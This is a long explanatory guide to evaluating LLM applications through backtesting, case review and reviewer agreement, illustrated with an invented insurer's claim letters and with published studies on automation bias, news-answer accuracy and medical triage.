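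A technical fault can also be used to test whether users override bad outputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) used a glitch in a risk-scoring tool at a child maltreatment hotline to study whether staff were more likely to override miscalculated scores. If the insurer's retrieval step supplied last year's policies for a week, the team could later identify the affected drafts and check whether handlers had overridden them more often than the rest.

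### Accepting a draft and agreeing with it

Backtesting treats an accepted draft as the user's own decision, but the draft may have influenced that decision. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that judges had less to fear from a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. A claims handler might likewise worry less about a mistake that was already in a draft from the company's own software.

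Several recent experiments have tested how professionals respond to wrong advice from an LLM. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the model. Those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

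The course evidently didn't protect them completely. But the comparison group received correct advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up trial, tested a remedy. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted serious errors in three of the cases. The control group saw only the advice. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a score, averaged from three LLMs of different families, that showed how reliable the advice was. Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers,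 and the group that saw the extra information did better by 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The benefit could therefore be small or substantial. Both groups received the same errors, so the trial measures how much the warnings helped, not how much harm the errors did. The warnings also depend on the other models detecting the mistake. If all three made the same mistake, the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis.

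Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a system makes by itself. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) avoided this problem by letting errors arise naturally. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. They could see an assistant's suggested diagnoses in randomly chosen consultations. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background with its suggestions hidden.

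Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6%) than without it (62.3%). When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see its suggestions and 38.8% of those where the doctor couldn't. So doctors often made the same mistake on their own, perhaps because the same symptoms misled them. The difference of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear from this study how much the assistant misled doctors. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

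A comparison like the one with unassisted doctors would also help interpret the invented insurer's table. Handlers who write letters from scratch also misread policies, so they might have made some of the 460 missed errors themselves. The insurer could estimate how many by having handlers write letters for a random sample of claims without seeing a draft.

Whether users catch an error also depends on its size and on their experience. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an LLM's ratings of teaching videos, some of which were deliberately wrong. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Noticing an error had little visible effect on whether they changed their own ratings, which they did in 21% of cases where the LLM was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right. The insurer should therefore report the catch rate separately for serious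 and minor errors, and shouldn't assume that a handler who sent a bad draft didn't notice anything wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence on the effect of experience, an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main set were wrong, so the numbers don't apply directly to a product in use.

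The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are. An insurer therefore has to measure its own catch rate rather than use one from a study of doctors.

### Vigilance when errors are rare

In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the advice was wrong. Errors are much rarer in a product that works well, and people find rare errors harder to spot. Psychologists have found this in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects and miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this also happens to trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that researchers have found it hard to prevent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the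 share of cases with a target well below 1% in real cancer screening and baggage checks.

A similar effect appears when a machine does the first search. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people checked images where a mock model had drawn boxes around supposed targets. As the model became more accurate, people worked faster and got more answers right overall, but they also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong object. The model was not an LLM, and finding a letter of the alphabet in an image is much simpler than checking a claim letter.

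*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising AI agents on tasks that sometimes contained silent defects, faults that the agent gave no sign of. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came directly after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. Participants often remained highly confident after missing a defect, so asking handlers whether they read the drafts carefully is a poor substitute for backtesting.

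If users become less vigilant as the application improves, an old catch rate will overstate the share of errors they catch. Suppose a new version reduces the invented insurer's wrong drafts from 940 a month to 200, and handlers, who now rarely see an error, catch only 20% of them. About 160 errors a month get past them, down from about 460, but a manager who still assumed a 51% catch rate would expect only 98. The team should repeat the backtest after each major change, even one that clearly improves the application.

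Rare errors are also a problem for the reviewers who do the backtest. Only 5% of the accepted drafts in the example are wrong, so a reviewer who reads only those may start to skim. Adding more reviewers may not help much. As *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains, people who work through the same mix of cases can develop the same bias, so they tend to miss the same errors. Shuffling the two samples together reduces the problem, because 140 of the 600 drafts, or 23%, are then wrong.

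Another option is to plant drafts with known errors in the handlers' normal work, with a check that stops these drafts from reaching customers. This directly measures the catch rate and may also keep handlers alert. However, if planted errors make handlers more careful, the measured rate will be higher than the rate without planted errors.

In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025), Breeden, who runs a risk consultancy, argues that human monitoring of LLMs in finance and insurance is bound to fail when errors are rare. He would have a second LLM compare each message with a list of statements that should be true of it, and send only the doubtful ones to people. A larger share of the messages people reviewed would then contain errors. But the second model can have similar weaknesses. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that checked drafts with company financial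 figures looked up more of the figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common. Presumably, it would check less in a product where errors are rare. Finding what the second model missed would require checking a sample of the messages it passed.

### Replaying past overrides

Teams can also use old overrides as a test set. In a replay, the team runs a new version of the application on past cases that users overrode and counts how many of the new outputs are right. A replay takes little effort and doesn't expose customers to the new version, but it almost always makes that version look better than it is.

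One reason is that an LLM can write a different answer each time. Some drafts in the store were wrong because the case was hard, and others were wrong by chance. A second attempt will correct many of the chance errors even if the application hasn't changed. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects any test that selects cases because they went badly.

Suppose the invented insurer replays the 480 overridden drafts that were wrong, and the new version gets 360 right. The team also reruns the old version on the same claims, and it gets 150 right. The improvement is then about 210 drafts, not 360. Running each version several times would give a steadier estimate.

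The replay also can't detect new errors in cases that the old version handled correctly. Compared with a second run of the old version, the new version might introduce errors into an additional 3% of the 8,740 correct drafts that handlers accepted. That would add about 260 wrong letters, more than the 210 that the change removed. A team that tested only past overrides would release a worse product and believe it was better. It would also learn nothing about the 460 errors that handlers had missed, which may be of a different kind from those they caught.

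The team can fix this by running both versions on a random sample of all past cases, including those where users accepted the output, and having reviewers grade the results without knowing which version produced them. The old overrides are still useful as a list of known faults to check before each release. In either case, the team has to restore the policies and file notes as they were at the time, or the new version will have information that the old one lacked.

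The Dartmouth study of AI-drafted replies to patients resembles a replay on ordinary past cases. *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that the drafts often introduced errors and unnecessary details and failed to ask relevant follow-up questions. The headline is more definite than the evidence, because the researchers had not yet measured how long doctors take to edit the drafts, which Dartmouth lists as future work.

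### Text with several acceptable versions

More than one letter can be acceptable for the same claim. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that LLM outputs can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes it harder to tell when a user has relied on them too much.

For this reason, reviewers should grade the draft and the final letter separately against the written standard, instead of asking which is better or how closely the draft resembles the letter. In the worked example, 75 of the 200 overrides replaced an acceptable draft with an acceptable letter. Those handlers may have spent time on a matter of taste, but they weren't wrong. If the team treated their letters as the only correct ones, it would count 75 acceptable drafts as failures, and might then adjust the application to copy the habits of whoever edits most.

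Partly correct drafts are easier to grade in pieces. The reviewer can check the coverage decision, the payment, the reason and the appeal deadline separately, and record whether the handler corrected each error. If a draft has two errors and the handler fixed only one, it counts as one error caught and one missed.

The standard for what counts as an error can change the results as much as the handlers' behaviour does. Suppose the insurer's reviewers also counted an unfriendly tone as an error, and so judged 160 of the 200 overridden drafts and 80 of the 400 accepted drafts to be wrong. With the same letters, the share of justified overrides would rise from 60% to 80%, but the estimated number of missed errors would rise to 1,840 and the catch rate would fall from 51% to 26%. The team should therefore define a material error in writing before grading starts, and keep that definition when comparing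 months.

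## Case review: grading a sample of answers

Reviewers of the invented insurer's letters graded a sample of drafts against a written standard, so that backtest included a case review. A team can also do a case review without a backtest. Before launch, it can collect old cases or write new ones.

The team first decides which cases the result should describe and draws a sample from them. It reads some cases without a checklist to find out what goes wrong, then writes the grading standard. Graders apply the standard without knowing which version of the application wrote each answer. Finally, the team uses the sample's grades to estimate results for the full set of cases.

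### Drawing the sample

The population is the full set of cases that the result should describe. For the invented insurer, this could be every draft written in June, or only the drafts that a handler opened. The team also has to decide what counts as one case. If it grades each letter separately, it will miss contradictions between letters about the same claim. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide based on courses for more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends reading the complete record of an interaction, including the documents that the application retrieved. The grader can then see whether a wrong payment figure came from the model or from a retrieved copy of last year's policy.

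A simple random sample is the easiest kind to analyse, because the share of errors in the sample is also the estimate for the population. The backtest used a stratified sample instead, drawing at random from each group of drafts so that the rarer group was well represented. Suppose that in another month the insurer's team divides 10,000 drafts by type of claim and grades 200 of each:

| Type of claim | Drafts in the month | Graded | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong drafts |
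|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 8,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 160 |
| Disputed | 1,500 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 150 |
| Injury | 500 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 75 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 54 | | 385 |

The graders found 54 errors in 600 drafts, or 9%, but that figure gives injury claims far too much influence. To estimate the rate for the month, the team multiplies each group's error rate by its share of all drafts:

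0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.05 × 15% = 3.85%.

A simple random sample of 600 drafts would have included only about 30 injury claims, too few to show clearly that they were the worst group. The stratified sample is slightly less precise for the whole month, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points compared with 1.5 for the simple random sample, because it includes fewer of the simple claims that make up most of the total.

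Many teams review the cases that users complain about. If customers complain about 80 of 10,000 letters and graders find 48 of those 80 wrong, the 60% error rate applies only to letters that drew complaints. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,920 were wrong. Those letters had no chance of being reviewed, so the sample can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. That estimate requires a sample in which every letter had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

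The same limit applies to other hand-picked samples. hamel.dev suggests using software to group similar records and choose a varied set of about 100 for a first reading. This helps find many kinds of failure, but the set deliberately includes more unusual cases than users normally bring, so its failure counts don't show how often the application fails in normal use. The guide also warns that a team whose application passes every test is probably not testing it hard enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. That advice suits a set of difficult cases. In a random sample, a 100% pass rate would be good news, though less conclusive than it looks.

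### Intervals for small error rates

The usual approximation for a confidence interval works poorly when errors are rare. For the backtest's 20 errors in 400 accepted drafts, it gives 2.9% to 7.1%. A better method, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, includes every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. With z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

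which gives 3.3% to 7.6%.

The two methods differ little, but the width of the interval matters much more for the backtest. Across 9,200 accepted drafts, an error rate of 3.3% to 7.6% means 300 to 700 missed errors, compared with the 460 used in the worked example. Even if the estimate of 480 caught errors were exact, handlers could have caught anywhere from 41% to 62% of all errors.

When graders find no errors, the usual approximation fails because it gives an interval of 0% to 0%. The rule of three is a simple replacement. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The highest plausible error rate is therefore about 3/n, or 1% for 300 cases. To lower this limit to 0.1%, the team would need to grade 3,000 cases without finding an error, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes a letter.

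Both calculations assume that graders notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors and find none in 300 letters, the true error rate could be about 1.25%.

### Why graders change their minds

hamel.dev recommends reading records before writing the grading standard, because graders who work through a checklist can overlook problems that aren't on it. Someone who knows the subject reads the records and writes free-form notes about whatever looks wrong, including faults that have nothing to do with the model. For example, if a support assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, that belongs in the notes even if the assistant has no way to fetch one. The reader then groups similar notes into categories and keeps reading until new records add no new categories.

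The guide recommends reading at least 30 records before asking an AI for suggestions, because the AI's guesses could influence what the reader notices. The guide describes its advice as opinion about what usually works, so the numbers 30 and 100 are rules of thumb.

People's standards change as they grade. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in 2024. People need criteria to grade answers, but grading helps them discover what their criteria are. The invented insurer's graders might begin by checking the payment and the reason for the decision. After 40 letters, they might notice that several otherwise correct refusals don't mention the customer's right to appeal, which they hadn't thought to check, and decide that this is a serious error.

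A change like this makes the first 40 grades incomparable with the rest. The team can use one set of letters to develop the standard and a fresh random sample to estimate the error rate. If the standard changes again during grading, graders have to regrade the earlier letters. If graders become stricter over a year as the letters improve, the error rate may stay flat and hide the improvement. Regrading some of last year's letters in each review would show how much the graders had changed.

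### Building an error scheme with experts

An error scheme lists the kinds of error graders should look for, with definitions and examples. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built one for a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Three scientists with 15 to 40 years of research experience examined answers about their own papers. From 68 questions and answers, the team identified 20 error patterns in seven categories, including invented citations and failures to combine information from several papers.

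One of the answers shows why the team needed experts. The question was how scientists had tested an array of microphones before using it. The model's developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist also noticed that the answer got the order of the tests wrong, which would be hard to spot without knowing the project's history.

The researchers then tried the scheme with ten other scientists. Without it, they tended to notice incorrect or incomplete answers. The scheme appeared to help them find errors they had missed, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Ten people is a small group, and a second look might have revealed some of these errors anyway. The result is consistent with the advice against starting with a checklist if experts first read the answers without the scheme and then use it.

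The written standard should also state which errors make an answer fail, and hamel.dev recommends grading pass or fail rather than on a five-point scale. Someone who isn't grading should then shuffle the letters and remove their version numbers and dates to keep the grading blind. Two people should grade some of the same letters to check that they understand the standard the same way.

### News answers: 22 broadcasters and four assistants

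One of the largest published case reviews, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (BBC/EBU, 2025), covers AI assistants' answers about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised it with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" One broadcaster asked them in two languages, which made 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760 in total. The organisers excluded refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody had time to review, which left 2,709.

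Journalists graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, added opinion, and context. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". According to DW (2025), the German broadcaster that took part, the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer. They may sometimes have guessed, since several broadcasters noticed that Copilot's answers were short and ChatGPT's were long and well structured.

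45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Three assistants from different companies told users that Francis was still Pope after his death, and one of them gave the date of his death in the same answer. Including minor issues, 81% of answers had a problem.

The 45% is also an average across four very different assistants. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the others ranged from 30% to 37%. Each assistant contributed about a quarter of the answers, regardless of its share of users. If ChatGPT handled 80% of news questions and the other three split the rest equally, the average would be about 38% with the same grades.

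The true margin of error is much wider than the roughly two percentage points you would get by treating the 2,709 answers as a random sample, because the answers concern only 30 questions, which differed greatly in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different 30 questions could easily have moved the average by more than two points. The organisers chose popular searches on which the most broadcasters had published something, so they at least didn't select questions for their difficulty.

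The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Most users wouldn't ask for this, and it may have affected the sourcing results. The graders worked for organisations that were calling on regulators to act on AI companies, and hiding the assistants' names couldn't correct for any general dislike of AI answers. Mixing in answers written by journalists would have helped, and would also have shown how often people make the same mistakes.

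The BBC had carried out a smaller review of answers from December 2024. In the BBC's own grades, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in that round to 37% of 237 in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large, but the two rounds were run differently. The first used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was. The second also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants, because its organisers had to fix the questions further in advance. This difference probably makes the improvement look larger than it was.

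The graders' examples also became the basis for an error scheme in the companion BBC/EBU toolkit. The scheme separates, for instance, invented links from inaccurate or unverifiable claims about sources. A developer could catch invented links automatically by checking whether each link works, but someone has to read the source to check a claim about it.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures, so a third round had probably not appeared by then. The time required may be part of the reason, because journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The models that produced the answers, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current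 assistants.

### ChatGPT Health: 60 constructed cases

Constructed cases let researchers test situations that a random sample would rarely include. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health assistant within days of its launch in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, which gave 960 responses. The variants differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient repeated a remark such as a friend's comment that it was nothing serious.

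Three physicians set the correct level of urgency from clinical guidelines. For half of the cases they accepted two neighbouring levels. The other half had one correct answer:

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

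Overall, 66% of these responses were correct, but that average depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers wrote, so the separate rows are more useful. The emergency row attracted the most attention because in 33 of 64 responses (52%) the assistant advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed emergency care.

The 64 responses come from only four cases, two versions each of a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. Changing the patient's race or sex doesn't create a new emergency, so the test is weak evidence about emergencies in general, though it is good evidence that the assistant handled the asthma scenario badly. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, all 128 responses had the right urgency. Combining the two sets would reduce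 the error rate from 52% to 17%, but neither figure is an estimate of how often real emergencies receive the wrong advice.

The design is much better at showing what changes the assistant's answer, because two variants can differ in a single detail. In one case, about a patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, although those results didn't make the patient any safer. A reviewer reading a random sample of real conversations might see the banner missing once without knowing why.

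According to Pulse Today, OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product. The prompt required the assistant to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much this format mattered by giving the basic variant of all 60 cases to six other models, first with the original prompt and then in other formats.

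On the four emergency cases, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to choose a letter in response to the same rewritten messages, it was 21%. All the free answers counted as errors had recommended same-day care. The scale had no such option, so the LLM judges that converted the answers into letters had to place them under "24–48 hours". Graders of any application can have this problem if the standard's categories don't cover the application's answers.

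A same-day appointment may be too slow for someone who is about to stop breathing, so it could be right to count those answers as errors. The replication doesn't rule out errors by ChatGPT Health, because the researchers couldn't test that product. But it does show that testing a single prompt format isn't enough to establish an error rate. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, the effect went the other way. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

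Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found reasons to question the reference answers. A physician reviewed 15 free answers that had been hard to classify and agreed with at least one LLM judge about what each answer recommended. But the physician's own view of the right care fell within the reference range for only 6 of the 15. These were unusually difficult answers, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole set. Still, this qualified physician saw several cases differently from the three physicians who set the reference levels, even though those three had agreed closely with each other.

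### Changi General Hospital: checking the facts behind the answer

Changi General Hospital in Singapore uses an LLM to summarise reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommend when the patient should have the next examination. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the hospital and a testing firm, SoftServe, reviewed about 100 old reports with names removed. For each report, experts supplied the correct recommendation and eight key facts, such as the number of polyps and the size of the largest.

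The testers compared the application's facts and recommendation with the experts'. They also wrote the medical guideline as a computer program to work out which recommendation a given set of facts should lead to. Finally, they checked for facts that contradicted each other, such as a size for the largest growth in a report that recorded no growths.

Some recommendations were right even though a fact behind them was wrong, because different facts can lead to the same recommendation. Similarly, a draft at the invented insurer might correctly refuse a claim because the policy had lapsed, but misread what the policy covers. A grader who checked only the decision would pass the draft, and the same misreading could lead to a wrong refusal for a customer whose policy is still in force.

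Checking intermediate facts also helps a team find the cause of an error. The team should check how the application reads the reports if the facts are wrong. If only the recommendation is wrong, the fault lies in how the application applies the guideline. The AI Verify Foundation considers the extra effort most worthwhile when mistakes would be serious. In this case, the two organisations needed about 30 hours.

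The hospital had to change its prompt slightly to make the application list the eight facts in a fixed format, so the tested version wasn't quite the one that staff used. The testers' program also lacked rules for some unusual cases, so a mismatch didn't always mean that the application was wrong. And the testers thought that 100 reports couldn't cover all the ways in which doctors write them. The hospital's error rates are confidential, so the case is useful as an example of a test design but not as evidence about the application's accuracy.

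### Rare harms and real use

Even a well-designed sample will usually miss a rare harm. If one in 2,000 of the invented insurer's letters revealed another customer's medical details, about five such letters would go out each month, but a random sample of 400 would have only an 18% chance of including one. Complaints are more useful here. They can't give an error rate, but a single one is enough to show that the fault exists. The team can then search all the letters for similar cases.

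Graders also see only the text, not its effect on the reader. A letter can be accurate and polite, yet leave the customer unsure whether the company will pay. In the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, grading the models' answers would have missed the trouble people had using them. Graders can guess how a reader would react, but claims handlers know what terms such as "excess" mean and may not notice that customers don't.

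Another weakness of constructed cases is that experts write differently from users. The ChatGPT Health cases gave precise durations and well-organised histories. Making such cases realistic without changing the correct answer seems difficult. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues had an LLM rewrite the cases in a patient's voice, a physician rejected 8 of the 60 rewrites because they had changed the urgency or the content.

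*A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answered Fitbit users' questions about their sleep, exercise and heart rate. Google researchers released it gradually to more than 13,000 volunteers and found problems that initial testing had not revealed. They then expanded the assistant to cover more types of data, remember earlier conversations and explain why it couldn't answer certain questions. The volunteers had signed up to try experimental features, so their questions may still have differed from those of ordinary customers. The researchers recommend updating the test set as people use the product, so that it gradually comes to resemble the questions they ask.

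## Agreement between reviewers, and automated graders checked against people

The ground truth for a claim letter or a medical answer is usually a person's judgement, and qualified reviewers can grade the same answer differently. A team needs to know how often and why reviewers disagree before it trusts their grades or tries to automate the grading with an LLM judge.

### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers can disagree because one of them was careless, because the standard is unclear, or because they want different things from a good answer. Suppose one of the invented insurer's reviewers fails a letter and another passes it. The first may have misread the payment figure. The standard may not specify whether a missing claim number is a material error. Or one reviewer may want refusals to be blunt so nobody misunderstands them, while the other thinks bluntness is unkind to someone whose house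 has burned down. A second reading would correct the misread figure and a new rule would settle the claim number, but the insurer has to decide how blunt refusals should be as a matter of policy.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) examined why experts disagreed. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs. An LLM sorted the recorded discussions by cause, so the percentages here are approximate. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Confusing text, or doubt about how far the proposal answered its question, accounted for 11%. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

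A slightly larger share, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Only more evidence can settle these disagreements. The invented insurer's reviewers might disagree about whether customers will understand a sentence, and the insurer could find out by asking some customers.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two reviewers at the invented insurer independently grade the 400 accepted letters from the backtest:

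| | Second reviewer: error | Second reviewer: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: error | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| First reviewer: no error | 10 | 370 | 380 |
| Total | 22 | 378 | 400 |

The two reviewers agree on 382 letters, or 95.5%. But most letters are fine, so two people who rarely flag anything would agree on most of them even if they flagged at random. Of the 30 letters that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only 12.

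Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ).

The first reviewer flags 5% of the letters and the second flags 5.5%. If their choices were unrelated, they would both flag 0.05 × 0.055 = 0.3% of letters and both pass 0.95 × 0.945 = 89.8%, so pₑ is about 90.05%. Kappa is therefore

(0.955 − 0.9005) ÷ (1 − 0.9005) = 0.55.

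A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these reviewers' agreement was a little over halfway between the two. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.75, because they flagged few letters.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If the reviewers still disagreed on 18 of 400 letters but each flagged half of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.91. A team therefore shouldn't compare the kappa from a set of difficult cases with the kappa from a random sample, or apply the same pass mark to both. It should also report the four counts alongside kappa. Here the counts show that the reviewers flag about the same number of letters but different ones, so neither is much stricter than the other.

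Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of reviewers. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 and 0 mean the same as for kappa. It can be calculated even when some reviewers skip some cases, and on a five-point scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. For the two reviewers above, alpha is also 0.55.

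### How often experts agree

Some of the best data come from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Typically, two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the judgements were passes, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. By a rough calculation, kappa is therefore a little under 0.4.

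Most of the variation in grades (81.8%) depended on the particular case and how each physician reacted to it. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians were not the cause.

Missing information and ambiguous wording in a conversation raised the odds of disagreement to 2.55 times those for conversations without any uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty had no visible effect. This is a reason for case review teams to give graders the whole file. But doing so won't remove most of the disagreement, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

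Agreement between reviewers varies widely with the question they are asked. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians judged whether the model had given in to the patient in 95 simulated emergency-care conversations, with a kappa of 0.94. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians had an average kappa of 0.61 on whether an answer was correct, but an alpha of only 0.21 on how difficult the question was. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people graded legal reasoning and had an alpha of 0.09 on how comprehensive it was, barely better than chance. People seem to agree more readily on whether something happened in a text than on how good the text is or how hard a question is.

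In *TASTE*, researchers choosing between two proposals initially agreed with each other 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't improve this, as agreement across all confidence levels was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers reported strong confidence after discussion. The researchers had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, so more time might have improved agreement.

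The final benchmark kept 92 pairs in which one confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time, or 83% counting only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. This filtering gives a cleaner test of a model but leaves out the close calls. If the invented insurer tested its application only on letters that every reviewer found easy to grade, it would learn little about disputed claims.

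### Majority vote, adjudication and the spread of grades

The invented insurer's two reviewers disagreed about 18 letters, so the error rate depends on whether the team counts those letters as errors. The rate is 3% if both reviewers must flag a letter and 7.5% if one flag is enough. Across the 9,200 accepted letters, those rates imply 276 and 690 missed errors, a range about as wide as the range from sampling error.

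With a third reviewer, the team could take a majority vote. This removes many careless errors, because two people rarely make the same one. But two reviewers can also outvote the only reviewer who noticed that a letter cites a cancelled policy.

In adjudication, another person examines the disputed cases and decides. For instance, a senior handler might find errors in 8 of the 18 disputed letters, which would bring the total to 20, or 5%. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a fourth physician adjudicated criteria on which two others disagreed. Adjudication works well when someone can check the answer against a document. For matters of taste, it makes one person's opinion the ground truth for the hardest cases. Adjudication also can't catch errors that both reviewers missed, unless the adjudicator reads some of the undisputed letters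 too.

The team can also report how reviewers split, for example that six of ten found a letter's tone acceptable. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, recommends keeping disagreement visible for subjective or culturally varied questions, where it may reflect differences between communities. It recommends stricter adjudication for dangerous, verifiable errors, such as recommending a drug that a patient must not take.

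The team should calculate kappa from the reviewers' first, independent grades. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle risks, measured agreement between its two experts from their initial judgements. The experts then discussed their differences until they agreed on every label, so agreement measured after the discussion would have been 100%.

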